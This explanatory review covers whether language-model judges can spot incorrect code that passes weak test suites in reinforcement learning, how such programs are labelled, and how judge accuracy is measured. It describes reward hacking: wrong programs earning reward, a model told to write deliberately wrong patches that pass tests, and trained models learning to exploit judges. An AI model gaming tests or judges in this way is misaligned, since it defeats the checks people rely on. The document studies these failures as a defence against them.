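# Can language model judges detect incorrect code without running it, and how is their discrimination measured?

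## Wrong programs that pass their tests

Developers often train code-writing language models on test results. The model writes a program, a set of automated tests (a test suite) runs it, and the model earns a reward if every test passes. Test suites are incomplete, so some wrong programs also pass and earn the reward. Some have proposed having a second language model read each program that passes, without running it, and estimate the probability that it is correct. This judge's ability to separate wrong programs from right ones varies a lot depending on who or what wrote them, and its measured ability also depends on how the experimenters decided which programs were wrong.

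### Training on test results

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs which earned a high reward become more likely. The rewards are "verifiable" when they come from an external, deterministic checker instead of a learned model of what people prefer. For code, the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a program passes all its unit tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a teaching version of such a checker in about twenty lines of Python. The checker writes the program and its tests to a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 if any fails or the run takes too long.

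Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, uses those ones and zeros to update the model. For each task, the model writes several programs, often eight, and the test suite scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each program's score to get its "advantage". If three of the eight pass, the average is 0.375, so each passing program gets an advantage of +0.625 and each failing program gets −0.375. Training makes programs like the passing ones more likely. The standard version also divides by the spread of scores within the group, a step that *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) leaves out. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

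### How a wrong program earns the reward

Take an invented task: return the second-largest distinct number in a list. Here is one attempt, with a suite of three tests.

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]

assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert second_largest([10, 4, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([5, 9]) == 5
```

The function sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item. It passes all three tests because none of them contains a repeated number. For `[4, 9, 9]` it returns 9, but the right answer is 4 because the task asked for distinct numbers. A correct version, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, removes duplicates first. It passes the same three tests and receives the same reward.

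The buggy function is a *false pass*, a program that passes the tests that determine the reward but is wrong. Many papers call this a "false positive" of the test suite, which is confusing when a judge is also involved, because judges make false positives too. The corrected function is a *genuine pass*, a program that passes the reward tests and that a stricter check treats as correct. A genuine pass may still be wrong, because real tasks have no perfect answer key and the stricter check, whether a bigger test suite or a human audit, also makes mistakes.

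Real false passes can look just as harmless. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, describe a patch (a set of edits to an existing codebase) that a model wrote for the Python library pandas. The patch passed every original test but ignored an argument called `into`. Such gaps are likely because tasks mined from GitHub reuse the tests that came with one particular fix, and the collectors usually check only that the original code fails those tests and the reference fix passes them. Zhang and colleagues point out that these checks show a model can earn the reward but don't rule out incorrect fixes earning it too.

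Test suites can also reject correct programs. Zhang and colleagues judged the tests of 2,001 tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. A judge that reads only accepted programs cannot correct these rejections.

### Why a false pass is not random noise

Much of the evidence on whether a judge can catch wrong programs that pass their tests comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a single-author preprint from July. Zhang trained small models with a weak test suite, then had stronger models read the wrong programs that had earned reward. Zhang labels the judge experiments exploratory, keeps them separate from the preregistered claims about training, and calls their main finding "a read-only discrimination result".

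The preprint's starting point is that false passes do not behave like random noise, although some analyses model checker errors that way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), for instance, simulates a checker that approves correct programs with one fixed probability and wrong programs with another. If such a checker gets 15% of its verdicts wrong at random, a wrong program earns about 15 rewards in a hundred attempts and a correct one about 85, so training still favours the correct one. Zhang cites experiments in which training tolerated random error rates of up to 15% with little loss.

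The duplicate-number bug is different because `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes those three tests every time, as the correct version does, so more sampling never reveals the difference. Within a GRPO group, a false pass and a genuine pass therefore get identical advantages, and if a group contains only false passes and failures, training reinforces only wrong code. Across the three small models in Zhang's preprint, this happened in 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups in which anything passed. That figure is approximate because it counts every program that failed a larger set of extra tests as a false pass, and the extra tests have errors of their own. It also measures how often only wrong code was rewarded, not how much damage this did, and Zhang found barely any difference on unseen tasks between models trained on the weak suite and models trained on the extra tests.

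### How common false passes are

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many tasks have test suites that a wrong patch can pass. Rajan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write deliberately wrong patches and ran each one against the task's own tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of issues from open-source Python projects, at least one wrong patch passed the tests for 14 of 49 tasks (28.5%). In R2E-Gym, a training collection of similar tasks, at least one passed for 4 of the 16 tasks with a usable result (25%).

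These samples are small. The 95% interval for 4 out of 16 is roughly 10% to 50%, and the 49 SWE-bench tasks came from only two of the benchmark's twelve repositories. The rate also depends on how much effort goes into the attack. On SWE-bench the model had up to three rounds and could see the failure logs from earlier ones. It got past 9 of the 49 test suites (18.4%) in the first round alone. On R2E-Gym it had only one attempt per task, so Rajan regards the 25% as a lower bound.

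An attack rate doesn't measure how often a model writes such patches when told to solve the task. Rajan's indirect evidence is that 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified scored about 14 percentage points higher on the tasks with weak test suites than on other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty, as one would expect if some of those passes were false. The reported interval (11.8 to 16.5 points) is almost certainly too narrow because it treats the submissions as independent, although they all answered the same 49 tasks.

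A more direct figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also gave the pandas example. They had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt tasks from the SWE-Gym collection eight times each and gathered 1,854 distinct patches that passed. False passes made up 26.1% of these patches and occurred in 224 of the 432 tasks that had any passing patch.

A patch counted as wrong only if two language models from different developers both called it incorrect and a script then showed that it changed behaviour shared by the original code and the reference fix. Such a script detects only what the patch broke, so it misses incomplete fixes, and a further 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined. This suggests that the true share of wrong patches is above a quarter. There is also some error in the other direction. When two of the authors checked 15 of the false passes without seeing the verdicts, one agreed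 that 10 were incorrect and the other agreed on 12.

The rate seems lower, but still substantial, on much shorter exercises. Zhang's preprint uses MBPP, a set of small Python problems with about three tests each. Another project later generated about 105 extra tests per problem. Before one small model had any reward training, 15.3% of its programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

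The rates have different denominators, so they cannot be averaged. A task with a weak test suite may never produce a false pass if the model reliably solves it, while another such task can produce hundreds.

### Why read the code instead of running more tests

The obvious fix for a weak test suite is to strengthen it. Where this is practical, few alternatives work better, but the approach has some problems.

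One limit on test suites is the computation needed to run them. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues found about 4,000 problems with five tests or fewer in a dataset used for this kind of training. They built a system to generate more tests, but judged that running all of them on every training sample would take too much computation, so they developed a way to shrink the suites.

For larger software projects, the bigger obstacle is getting the code to run at all. According to *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), each repository needs a packaged environment with the right dependencies, the relevant tests, and scripts to run them and parse the output. Automated tools can set this up for only a limited share of repositories, and many private or older codebases lack a reproducible environment or decent tests. *Aletheia* (2026) gives similar reasons for training models to score code without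 running it.

Generated tests are also often wrong. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the bad patches, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the correct solution. Even useful tests can reject correct solutions. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the rate of false passes from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from 100% to 80.52%.

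A test catches a bug only if someone chose an input that triggers it. Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts that had exposed false passes into new tests, and these caught only 25% of the false passes in a sample of patches from later training. A reader can sometimes find a bug without guessing an input, for example by noticing that the task requires "distinct" results but nothing in the code removes duplicates.

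*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives a subtler case from the web framework Django. Two patches both aim to print a year as two digits, and one of them calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. A model reasoning casually assumed this was Python's built-in `format` function and concluded that both patches print "76" for the year 476. When the prompt required evidence for each step, the model searched the file and found, without running the code, that Django defines its own `format` there, which expects a date object, so the patch crashes.

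An *execution-free judge* is a language model that assesses a program by reading it and the task, without any test run or program output. The set-ups can differ considerably. Ugare and Chandra's judge could search the repository, read the test code and even run small stand-alone scripts to check how Python behaves, but it could not run the project's own code. Zeng and colleagues' judge could also search the repository, and it was given a reference fix as well. A correct answer to compare against presumably makes the job easier, so a score from that set-up may not carry over to a judge that sees only the task and the program.

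*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) lets its judge write and run its own tests and submit an input that it expects to break the program. If the input is valid and does break the program, the program is wrong, even if it passed the official tests. Failing to find such an input does not prove the program correct. A judge that cannot run code has neither test results nor a confirmed failing input, so its verdicts can be assessed only by trying it on programs whose correctness or incorrectness has been established by other means.

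### What it would mean for a judge to work

Whether a judge "works" could mean several things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Detection could mean that the judge tends to give false passes (wrong programs that pass their tests) a lower probability of being correct than genuine passes. Experimenters measure this on a fixed set of labelled programs. This is the best-studied part of the question, and the results depend heavily on which model wrote the code. Zhang's judges did well on a small model's mistakes and much worse on those of stronger models.

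Detecting false passes, the wrong programs that pass their tests, could also mean separating them from genuine passes well enough to act on the result. This requires a cut-off score below which a program loses its reward or goes to a human reviewer. For example, suppose 5 of 100 accepted programs are false passes. A judge that catches 4 of them but also flags one in ten genuine passes would flag about 14 programs, about 10 of which are correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful it is to withhold a deserved reward compared with rewarding a bug, which can't be determined by measuring the judge alone.

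In the most demanding sense, detecting incorrect code requires a judge to stay reliable once models train against its verdicts. Training then favours whatever the judge accepts, including wrong code that reads well. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that language-model judges are weakest here. It says they need few resources to run and come closer than unit tests to what the user wanted, but a model that keeps improving learns to exploit them. Zeng and colleagues had a more hopeful result, in which a model trained on their judge's scores came close to the performance of one trained on real test runs. A test on a fixed set of programs cannot decide between these views if all the programs were written before anyone rewarded a model for satisfying the judge.

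## How the right and wrong programs are labelled

Testing a judge requires programs already labelled right or wrong. Zhang labelled programs automatically with two sets of tests, then audited those the tests marked wrong. In the most thoroughly audited model family, the audit confirmed bugs in fewer than half of those programs.

### Two sets of tests

The tasks are 378 of the MBPP exercises. Their original tests, 3.1 per task on average, are the *reward tests*. The *extra tests*, 105.4 per task on average, come from MBPP+, which the EvalPlus project generated for the same tasks.

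A program that passes the reward tests counts as a false pass if it fails the extra tests and as a genuine pass if it passes them too. Programs that fail the reward tests are not used to test the judge.

"MBPP+" often refers to the original and extra tests together, but Zhang ran the extra tests on their own. The two sets share no tests on 313 of the 378 tasks, so the larger set isn't simply a stricter version of the smaller one. A program can pass a hundred extra tests and still fail one of the original three. In the training runs that Zhang rewarded with the extra tests alone, 987 of 70,431 rewarded programs (1.4%) failed at least one original test. These failures don't affect the labels, since both labels require a program to pass the reward tests.

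The expected answers in the extra tests come from running the dataset's reference solution on each generated input. So a program is labelled "wrong" if it disagreed with the reference solution, crashed or ran out of time on at least one of about a hundred inputs. The cause is usually a bug in the program, but there are several other possible causes.

### Correct programs that fail the extra tests

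Task Mbpp/806 asks for the length of the longest run of uppercase letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug. Its main loop works roughly like this:

```python
for ch in text:
    if ch.isupper():
        cnt += 1
    else:
        res = cnt        # should be max(res, cnt)
        cnt = 0
```

For `"Aaa"` the right answer is 1. The reference program's loop stores 1 at the first lowercase letter, then overwrites it with 0 at the second. Because of this bug, 48 of the task's 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers, so every fully correct solution counts as a false pass. Conversely, a program with the same bug would match the reference on every test and count as a genuine pass.

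Mbpp/267 has faulty test inputs. The task's conditions require an integer, but three of the extra tests supply floating-point numbers such as `1000000.0`. Solutions written for integers crash on these, while the reference solution passes because its formula also works in floating-point arithmetic. Zhang attributed all 97 false passes recorded on this task to the tests.

The task in Mbpp/639 is to remove names that start with a lowercase letter from a list. The reference solution also removes names with a capital after the first letter, such as "McDonald", though the task description doesn't include this rule. Code that follows the description fails 38 of the 111 extra tests, and Zhang excused all 73 recorded false passes.

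In Mbpp/771, programs must check whether the brackets in an expression are balanced, and one extra test uses an empty string. The task doesn't specify whether an empty expression is balanced. Of the 81 recorded false passes, 60 failed only this test, so Zhang classed them as ambiguous. The other 21 also failed other tests and were still labelled wrong.

The typical false pass on Mbpp/781 gives correct answers but is so slow that the test program stops it on large inputs. Zhang treats speed as separate from correctness. Of the 78 records on this task, only two were confirmed as bugs.

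These cases need different remedies. The correct programs for 806 and 267 have the wrong label and could be relabelled. Task 771 has no agreed answer, so there is no right label, and it would be odd to mark a judge down for either verdict. Whether 781 is a labelling error depends on what the code is needed for. If slow code is useless in practice, the extra tests correctly rejected it.

Tests written by language models have worse problems. Rajan's generated tests often failed on the correct solution. One expected Django's `escape()` function to decode HTML entities, when it actually encodes them, and a language-model judge had read and approved that test. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models wrote whole test suites in a single attempt without extended reasoning. These suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions, mainly because the models invented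 requirements that were not in the task.

Running each new test on a known-correct program catches most of these errors. When Chen and colleagues discarded every test suite that rejected a known-correct program, the share of correct solutions rejected fell from 58–92% to 5% or less, although only 5% to 39% of the suites remained. They could repair many of the discarded suites by replacing each wrong expected answer with the output of a reference solution. MBPP+ also takes its expected answers from reference solutions, so this repair would not fix Mbpp/806, where the reference solution is wrong.

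### From sampling to a full audit

Zhang's first two attempts to check the labels failed. The first was a blind hand-check of 24 false passes, planned as a condition for starting the main experiment. Eight of the 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests, so Zhang declared the check void. The scoring program did not cause the problem, since it agreed with the official EvalPlus software on all 24.

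The replacement check was a search for evidence against the verdict on 20 programs classed as confirmed wrong. It overturned six verdicts, and Zhang later put the best estimate at seven. Zhang also calculated afterwards, from numbers already in the signed plan, that this check had only about a 1% chance of passing. From then on, a check could go ahead only with a published calculation showing at least an 80% chance of passing if the labelling method was sound. The failure counts are not general error rates, because the samples came from only five tasks, chosen from among those with many false passes.

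Zhang then dropped sampling and audited all 2,821 false passes recorded while training one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Written rules, specific to each task and signed by a human adjudicator, sorted every record. A record could be a real bug, or it could fall under one of four other causes:

- the extra tests reject correct code
- the inputs break the task's stated conditions
- the reference solution follows an unstated convention
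- the program hit a time or resource limit

A record that the audit confirms as wrong code is an *audited false pass*. Zhang's term is "verified-wrong".

If no trained model ever passes a task's extra tests, the tests may be broken, but Zhang found that the same pattern appears when several training runs share one wrong convention. Someone still has to read the task to tell which explanation is right.

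Under the first signed set of rules, 68.84% of the records counted as real bugs. The share fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang added rules. The final figure has a wide interval because the records cluster by task. Two other model families went through the same process.

| Model | Recorded false passes | Audited false passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 2,821 | 1,342 | 47.57% |
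| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 2,151 | 976 | 45.37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,176 | 1,366 | 62.78% |

The Llama share is probably the least reliable, because Zhang audited that family least. A longer audit might well have lowered it, as it did for Qwen.

Each added rule could only remove programs from the count of wrong ones, so the share could only fall. This helps guard against exaggerating how much wrong code was rewarded. But a rule that excused a real bug by mistake would also lower the share, and the procedure doesn't show that the last round of rules caught all the remaining defects in the tests.

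The bad labels are concentrated in a small number of tasks. The average share of real bugs is about 81% when each task counts equally, compared with 47.57% when each record counts equally. Tasks 267, 639, 771 and 781 account for 306 of the 1,479 records that the audit did not confirm. Dropping a few bad tasks before testing a judge would therefore make the labels much cleaner with little work.

The audit's larger gap is that it covered only the false passes and did not look for wrong programs among the genuine passes. Zhang used audited false passes to test judges on the small models' mistakes, but describes no such audit for the frontier models' own errors.

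### What wrong labels do to a judge's score

An execution-free judge assigns each program a probability of being correct. One minus that probability is the program's *suspicion score*. The usual measure of how well these scores separate false passes from genuine passes is the *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that a random false pass gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine pass, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

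Suppose a fraction *a* of the programs labelled wrong are actually right, a fraction *b* of those labelled right are actually wrong, and the judge scores each mislabelled program as it scores other programs of its true class. If we draw one program from each labelled group, there are four possible combinations of true classes. *A* stands for the true AUC.

| Drawn from the "wrong" pile | Drawn from the "right" pile | Share of pairs | Chance that the first gets the higher suspicion score |
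|---|---|---|---|
| really wrong | really right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| really wrong | really wrong | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| really right | really right | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| really right | really wrong | ab | 1 − A |

The observed AUC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares. To simplify it, write *A* as 0.5 + *d*, where *d* is the judge's advantage over guessing. Every row then contributes 0.5 times its share, and the shares sum to one, so that part comes to 0.5. The first row adds (1 − a)(1 − b)*d* and the last row subtracts *abd*, which leaves (1 − a − b)*d*. So

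**observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)**

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, prove the same relation in terms of ranking error, which is one minus AUC.

For an invented example, take 100 programs labelled wrong, of which 40 are really right, and 100 labelled right, of which 10 are really wrong. The judge's true AUC is 0.90. There are 10,000 pairs:

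- 5,400 pairs have correct labels, and the judge ranks 90% of them in the expected order, or 4,860.
- 4,200 pairs contain two programs of the same true class, and half of them come out in the expected order by chance, or 2,100.
- 400 pairs have both labels reversed, and only 10% come out in the expected order, or 40.

That makes 7,000 out of 10,000, an observed AUC of 0.70. The formula gives the same answer, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. These labels make a respectable judge look mediocre, and even a perfect judge could score only 0.75 on them.

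One can invert the formula to estimate the true AUC, but this is risky when the error rates are uncertain. If the observed AUC is 0.70, the estimate is 0.90 assuming *a* + *b* is 0.5, and 1.00 assuming it is 0.6. Inverting the formula also multiplies any sampling error in the observed AUC, by 2 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

The formula also depends on mislabelled programs being typical of their true class, which they often won't be. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study labels whose chance of being wrong varies from item to item. In one of their models, errors are most common on items that are inherently hard to classify, which they consider reasonable for human annotation. They prove that, for a broad class of such errors, a method that learns the best ranking from noisy labels also learns the best ranking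 for clean ones. This is reassuring for training a classifier, but it doesn't give a particular judge's true AUC.

With code, the assumption could fail in a way that makes the judge look better than it is. A wrong program that passes a hundred extra tests probably has a subtle bug, which the judge may well miss too. Suppose that 100 programs are correctly labelled wrong, and the judge separates them from truly right programs with an AUC of 0.90. Another 10 wrong programs are mislabelled as right, and the judge scores them exactly like right ones, so the observed AUC stays at 0.90. The true AUC over all 110 wrong programs is about 0.86, because the judge's AUC on those 10 is only 0.5. The formula would have predicted an observed AUC below the true one.

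Correct programs that fail the extra tests can also be atypical. A solution that handles the empty string unusually might fail the tests and also get a lower correctness rating from the judge. Mislabelling it would then lower the observed AUC less than the formula predicts. All 97 records on Mbpp/267 were mislabelled together, so the judge's ratings on that one task could noticeably change the result.

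### Other ways to get labels

One alternative is to use solutions that people submitted to contests. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and M-A-P, has 456 problems from programming competitions and over 30,000 human-written solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones per problem. Its developers measure the share of correct solutions that each test suite accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects, and they report 100% for both.

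Sixty-seven experienced competitors wrote tests specifically to defeat the incorrect solutions already in the collection, so that figure shows that the tests fit those programs and doesn't estimate how they would do on new ones. The developers seem to have recognised this problem, since they also had a team of contest medallists review every suite by hand.

Contest entries over-represent the mistakes people make on hard algorithmic problems, such as overlooking corner cases and writing solutions that are too slow. Contest rules count a slow program as wrong, so slow solutions like those for Mbpp/781 would be labelled wrong instead of right. Many rejected entries would fail even a weak test suite. A fair test of a judge would therefore include only the entries that pass a small set of reward tests. Zhang's labelling method applies this filter automatically.

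Planting bugs gives researchers more control. Rajan's method asks a model for wrong patches and keeps those that pass the project's tests, so it produces programs that a weak suite accepts. However, it over-represents faults that fit gaps in the tests. There is also no particular reason to expect these deliberate faults to look to a reader like honest mistakes, which come from misunderstanding the task.

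In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) planted bugs and checked them by running the code. They took code from public GitHub repositories and had a model change exactly one element, for example by inventing a method name or importing a module that doesn't exist. They then ran both versions and kept a pair only if the original ran without errors and the altered version failed with the error that the change should cause. Three human experts reviewed the 1,957 remaining pairs. They rejected 6 and edited 207, and the edited pairs were run and checked again.

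The labels for the altered programs are very reliable. The labels for the originals are less so, because a program can run without errors and still be incorrect. Pairing the programs prevents a judge from scoring well just by recognising which tasks tend to have bad solutions, since both programs in a pair share the same surrounding code.

Erfanian and colleagues cover a much narrower range of errors, though: invented methods, invalid parameters, undefined variables and bad imports. They deliberately leave out logic errors because execution alone can't confirm them. They also tested each pair of programs on a panel of four language-model judges, giving the pair one point for each judge that accepted the altered version and half a point for each that rejected the original, and kept only pairs that scored at least one point. The benchmark therefore over-represents crashes that fool those particular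 judges.

Crashes from calls to nonexistent methods should be rare among false passes, because a program normally fails and gets no reward if a reward test reaches such a call. The bug in `sorted(xs)[-2]` is that it doesn't remove duplicates, which can give a wrong answer but doesn't cause a crash. A judge's success at spotting invented methods is therefore weak evidence that it would notice this bug.

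## How a judge reads a program and where it goes wrong

An execution-free judge reads a prompt containing the task description, the program and an instruction on how to answer, and it responds in text. For example, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) gave their judges a function's description and signature, along with one candidate implementation. One of their prompts asked for a 0 (wrong) or a 1 (correct), with a rationale.

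Given the second-largest-number task and the buggy solution `sorted(xs)[-2]`, a judge might start by restating the requirement, including the word "distinct". It might then work through an input such as `[4, 9, 9]`. This list is already sorted, so `[-2]` gives 9, but the correct answer is 4. The judge therefore answers 0 or, if prompted for a probability, something like "3% likely to be correct".

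The judge traces the program without running it, so each step is a prediction of what Python would do, and one wrong prediction can make the verdict wrong. The judge can also pick an uninformative input. If it traces only `[1, 2, 3]`, it gets the correct output, which adds nothing to the test suite's results.

A script or a person then has to find the verdict in the judge's reply, which was a problem with older models. In Crupi and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave no usable verdict on 22% of the Python functions, while GPT-4-turbo failed to give one on 7 of 1,281.

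### Verdicts, scores and choices

Calculating an AUC requires a score for each program, so that any wrong program can be compared with any right one. The score can be a stated probability or a rating, although a coarse rating scale produces many ties. If the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, the AUC is just the average of the share of wrong programs rejected and the share of right ones accepted, and it can't show how those shares would change if the judge were a little stricter. Asking the same judge several times and counting its rejections would give a finer score, but would take several times as much computation.

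Some judges instead see two programs and pick the better one. Neither program gets its own score, so AUC can't be calculated. The judge's accuracy resembles AUC, which is also based on pairs of programs, but here the judge sees both programs at once and can compare them line by line.

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared rating programs separately with choosing between them, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. When ten models rated each program separately from 1 to 5, the two programs got the same rating in 37% to 60% of pairs, depending on the model. QwQ-32B, one of the ten, rated the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, rated the incorrect one higher in 7%, and gave both the same rating in the rest. When it had to choose between the two programs directly, it picked the correct one about 76% of the time.

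Jiang and colleagues conclude that judging programs in pairs works better than rating them separately. But part of the gap between the two methods comes from how they treat ties. If a tie counts as half, as it does in the AUC, QwQ-32B's separate ratings score 69%, about 7 points below its pairwise score. A finer scale than 1 to 5 might narrow the gap further.

Choosing from a pair has a more basic drawback as a check on rewards, because it works only when one of the programs is right. Some groups in Zhang's training runs contained false passes but no genuine pass. A judge forced to choose between two of those false passes would approve a wrong program.

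### Reference answers, training and search

One way to help a judge is to show it a correct solution, as Zeng and colleagues did. Crupi and colleagues deliberately did not provide one because someone reviewing new code usually doesn't have one.

Jiang and colleagues told general-purpose models to write their own solution first, then compare the two candidates with it. This presumably helps only when the judge's solution is right, and even a right solution could mislead the judge if the task is ambiguous. On the bracket-balancing task, for example, a judge whose solution returns `False` for an empty string may flag as incorrect a reasonable program that returns `True`. Solving the task first may or may not also make a judge harder to fool once a model trains against it.

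Judges can also be trained. *Aletheia* describes verifiers trained by reinforcement learning on competition problems. Eight models wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and a script ran them to measure the share of tests each one passed. The researchers then built lists of two to five programs in which exactly one passed every test. The verifier read a list without running the programs and received a reward of 1 for picking the correct one and 0 otherwise.

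In the training lists, the wrong programs passed at most half of their tests. The largest verifier, with 14 billion parameters, picked the correct program in 88.0% of new lists of the same kind. Random guessing would be right about 32% of the time, since the lists are spread evenly over the four lengths. The verifier's accuracy was 83.7% when stronger models had written the programs, and 66.8% when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests.

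That last result is the most relevant to false passes, whose bugs also tend to show up on few inputs. But the verifier was choosing from a list that contained a correct program, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would score one program alone.

These verifiers did much better with longer reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.2% on the ordinary lists when its output during training was limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and 88.0% when the limit was 16,384. The smallest verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained less from the higher limit and reached only 49.6%.

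Training a model to judge doesn't guarantee that it will judge code well. Jiang and colleagues tested several models that other groups had trained as general-purpose judges. One of them, Self-Taught-70B, chose the correct program in 57% of code-generation pairs, where guessing would get about 50%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller general model that reasons at length before answering, chose correctly in 71%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the training data for judges contains too little code and too much about general human preferences.

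In a more elaborate design, the judge examines a program several times from different angles. *MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of steps and spends more effort on those that have produced better results so far. At each step, the model checks one aspect of the program and answers yes or no. At the end of a sequence, a majority vote over these answers is combined with an overall assessment to give a verdict.

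The search also needs some way to tell good sequences from bad ones without knowing the right answer. Wang and colleagues use simulated test runs:

1. Before the search, GPT-4o reads the task and writes test inputs with their expected outputs, keeping only those that it repeatedly confirms.
2. After each sequence, the judge model sees some of these inputs without the expected outputs. It plays the part of a Python interpreter, going through the program line by line and tracking the variables.
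3. If its predicted outputs match the expected ones on every chosen test, the simulation counts the program as correct. Otherwise it counts it as wrong.
4. A sequence of checks earns a reward if its verdict agrees with the simulation, and sequences with more reward are more likely to supply the final answer.

On 100 competition-level tasks from the APPS collection, this raised the accuracy of one 16-billion-parameter model from 41% to 80%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of the time, got 78% in a single pass. With only 100 tasks, the 95% interval around 80% runs from roughly 71% to 87%, so the improvement over the model's direct verdicts is clear, but the lead over o1-mini is not.

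The gain was also much smaller on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical Python tasks. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% when asked directly and 71.2% with the search, but it scored 70.4% with a far simpler rating prompt. The method's final output is a yes or no, so as published it doesn't rank programs.

Breaking a judgement into small checks can make it less accurate. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested a system in which one model assesses a program, another turns the assessment into a list of claims, and a third checks each claim without seeing the original reasoning. Given pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench, the system chose whichever had more of its claims confirmed. It picked the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons, while the same underlying model picked it in 73.4% when asked directly.

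Most failures were ties. In 76.6% of comparisons the system used identical questions for both programs, and the checker tended to answer yes whatever the question. A claim such as "the function handles an empty list" may be true of both the correct program and the incorrect one, so even a careful check of it can't tell them apart.

### How often judges are right

CodeJudgeBench has 5,352 pairs, 2,103 of them from ordinary code generation. In the rest, the judge chooses between two repairs of a broken program or between two test cases. Jiang and colleagues used 1,055 competition problems and had several strong models of early 2025 write multiple solutions to each. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. They dropped problems on which a model's attempts were all correct or all incorrect, and drew one correct and one incorrect solution at random for each of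 the others.

Twenty-six judges evaluated each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The order changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, so results from a single order would have been misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge on code generation, with an accuracy of 82.0% averaged over both orders, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 79.2%. Models that didn't reason at length mostly scored between 53% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

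Jiang and colleagues defined the difficulty of each pair in the benchmark by how many of the top judges had judged it correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.9% of the "easy" pairs right and 62.2% of the "hard" ones, but low scores on hard pairs are partly a result of this definition, because pairs were labeled hard when judges got them wrong. This probably explains why many judges did worse than a coin toss on those pairs.

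The hardest lists in *Aletheia* are better evidence that subtle errors are harder to spot, because the researchers sorted programs by the share of tests they passed, without looking at any judge's answers. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* (2026) also reports that judges struggle on harder coding problems, whether they predict correctness directly or write unit tests. Combining the two approaches worked consistently better than either alone.

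Judges' accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. Twelve judges averaged about 79% accuracy on solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65% on solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate when judging its own solutions (70%) than Claude's (90%).

One explanation is that the stronger coding model makes subtler mistakes. Another is that its pairs tend to come from harder problems, because a pair exists only where a model solved a problem on some attempts and failed on others. CodeJudgeBench can't separate these explanations, but either would make a judge less useful for checking a strong model's code.

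The wrong programs in CodeJudgeBench are also ordinary ones, and some may fail on the simplest input. An accuracy of 82% on that benchmark therefore probably overstates how well judges would detect false passes, although no experiment here compares the two directly.

Crupi and colleagues' results show that slightly older judges were much worse. They collected 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the eight models that served as judges. They discarded problems whose tests were obviously too weak. An empty function passed every test for 9 of the original 230 Java problems, and a function that only returned a default value passed every test for another 17.

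Even the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the incorrect Java methods and rejected 28% of the correct ones. On Python, it accepted 35% of the incorrect functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. Treating these verdicts as a two-level score gives AUCs of about 0.61 for Java and 0.56 for Python, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

GPT-4-turbo also rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of all passing Java methods. Crupi and colleagues suggest this is because human code looks less natural to a language model. Another possible explanation is that the models' passing solutions came mainly from easier problems, which would also be easier to judge.

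### Misses and false alarms

A judge makes a *miss* when it accepts a false pass and raises a *false alarm* when it flags a genuine pass. The same terms apply to ordinary wrong and right code. Many papers call a miss a "false positive" because the judge wrongly labels the code correct, but others use that term for a false alarm.

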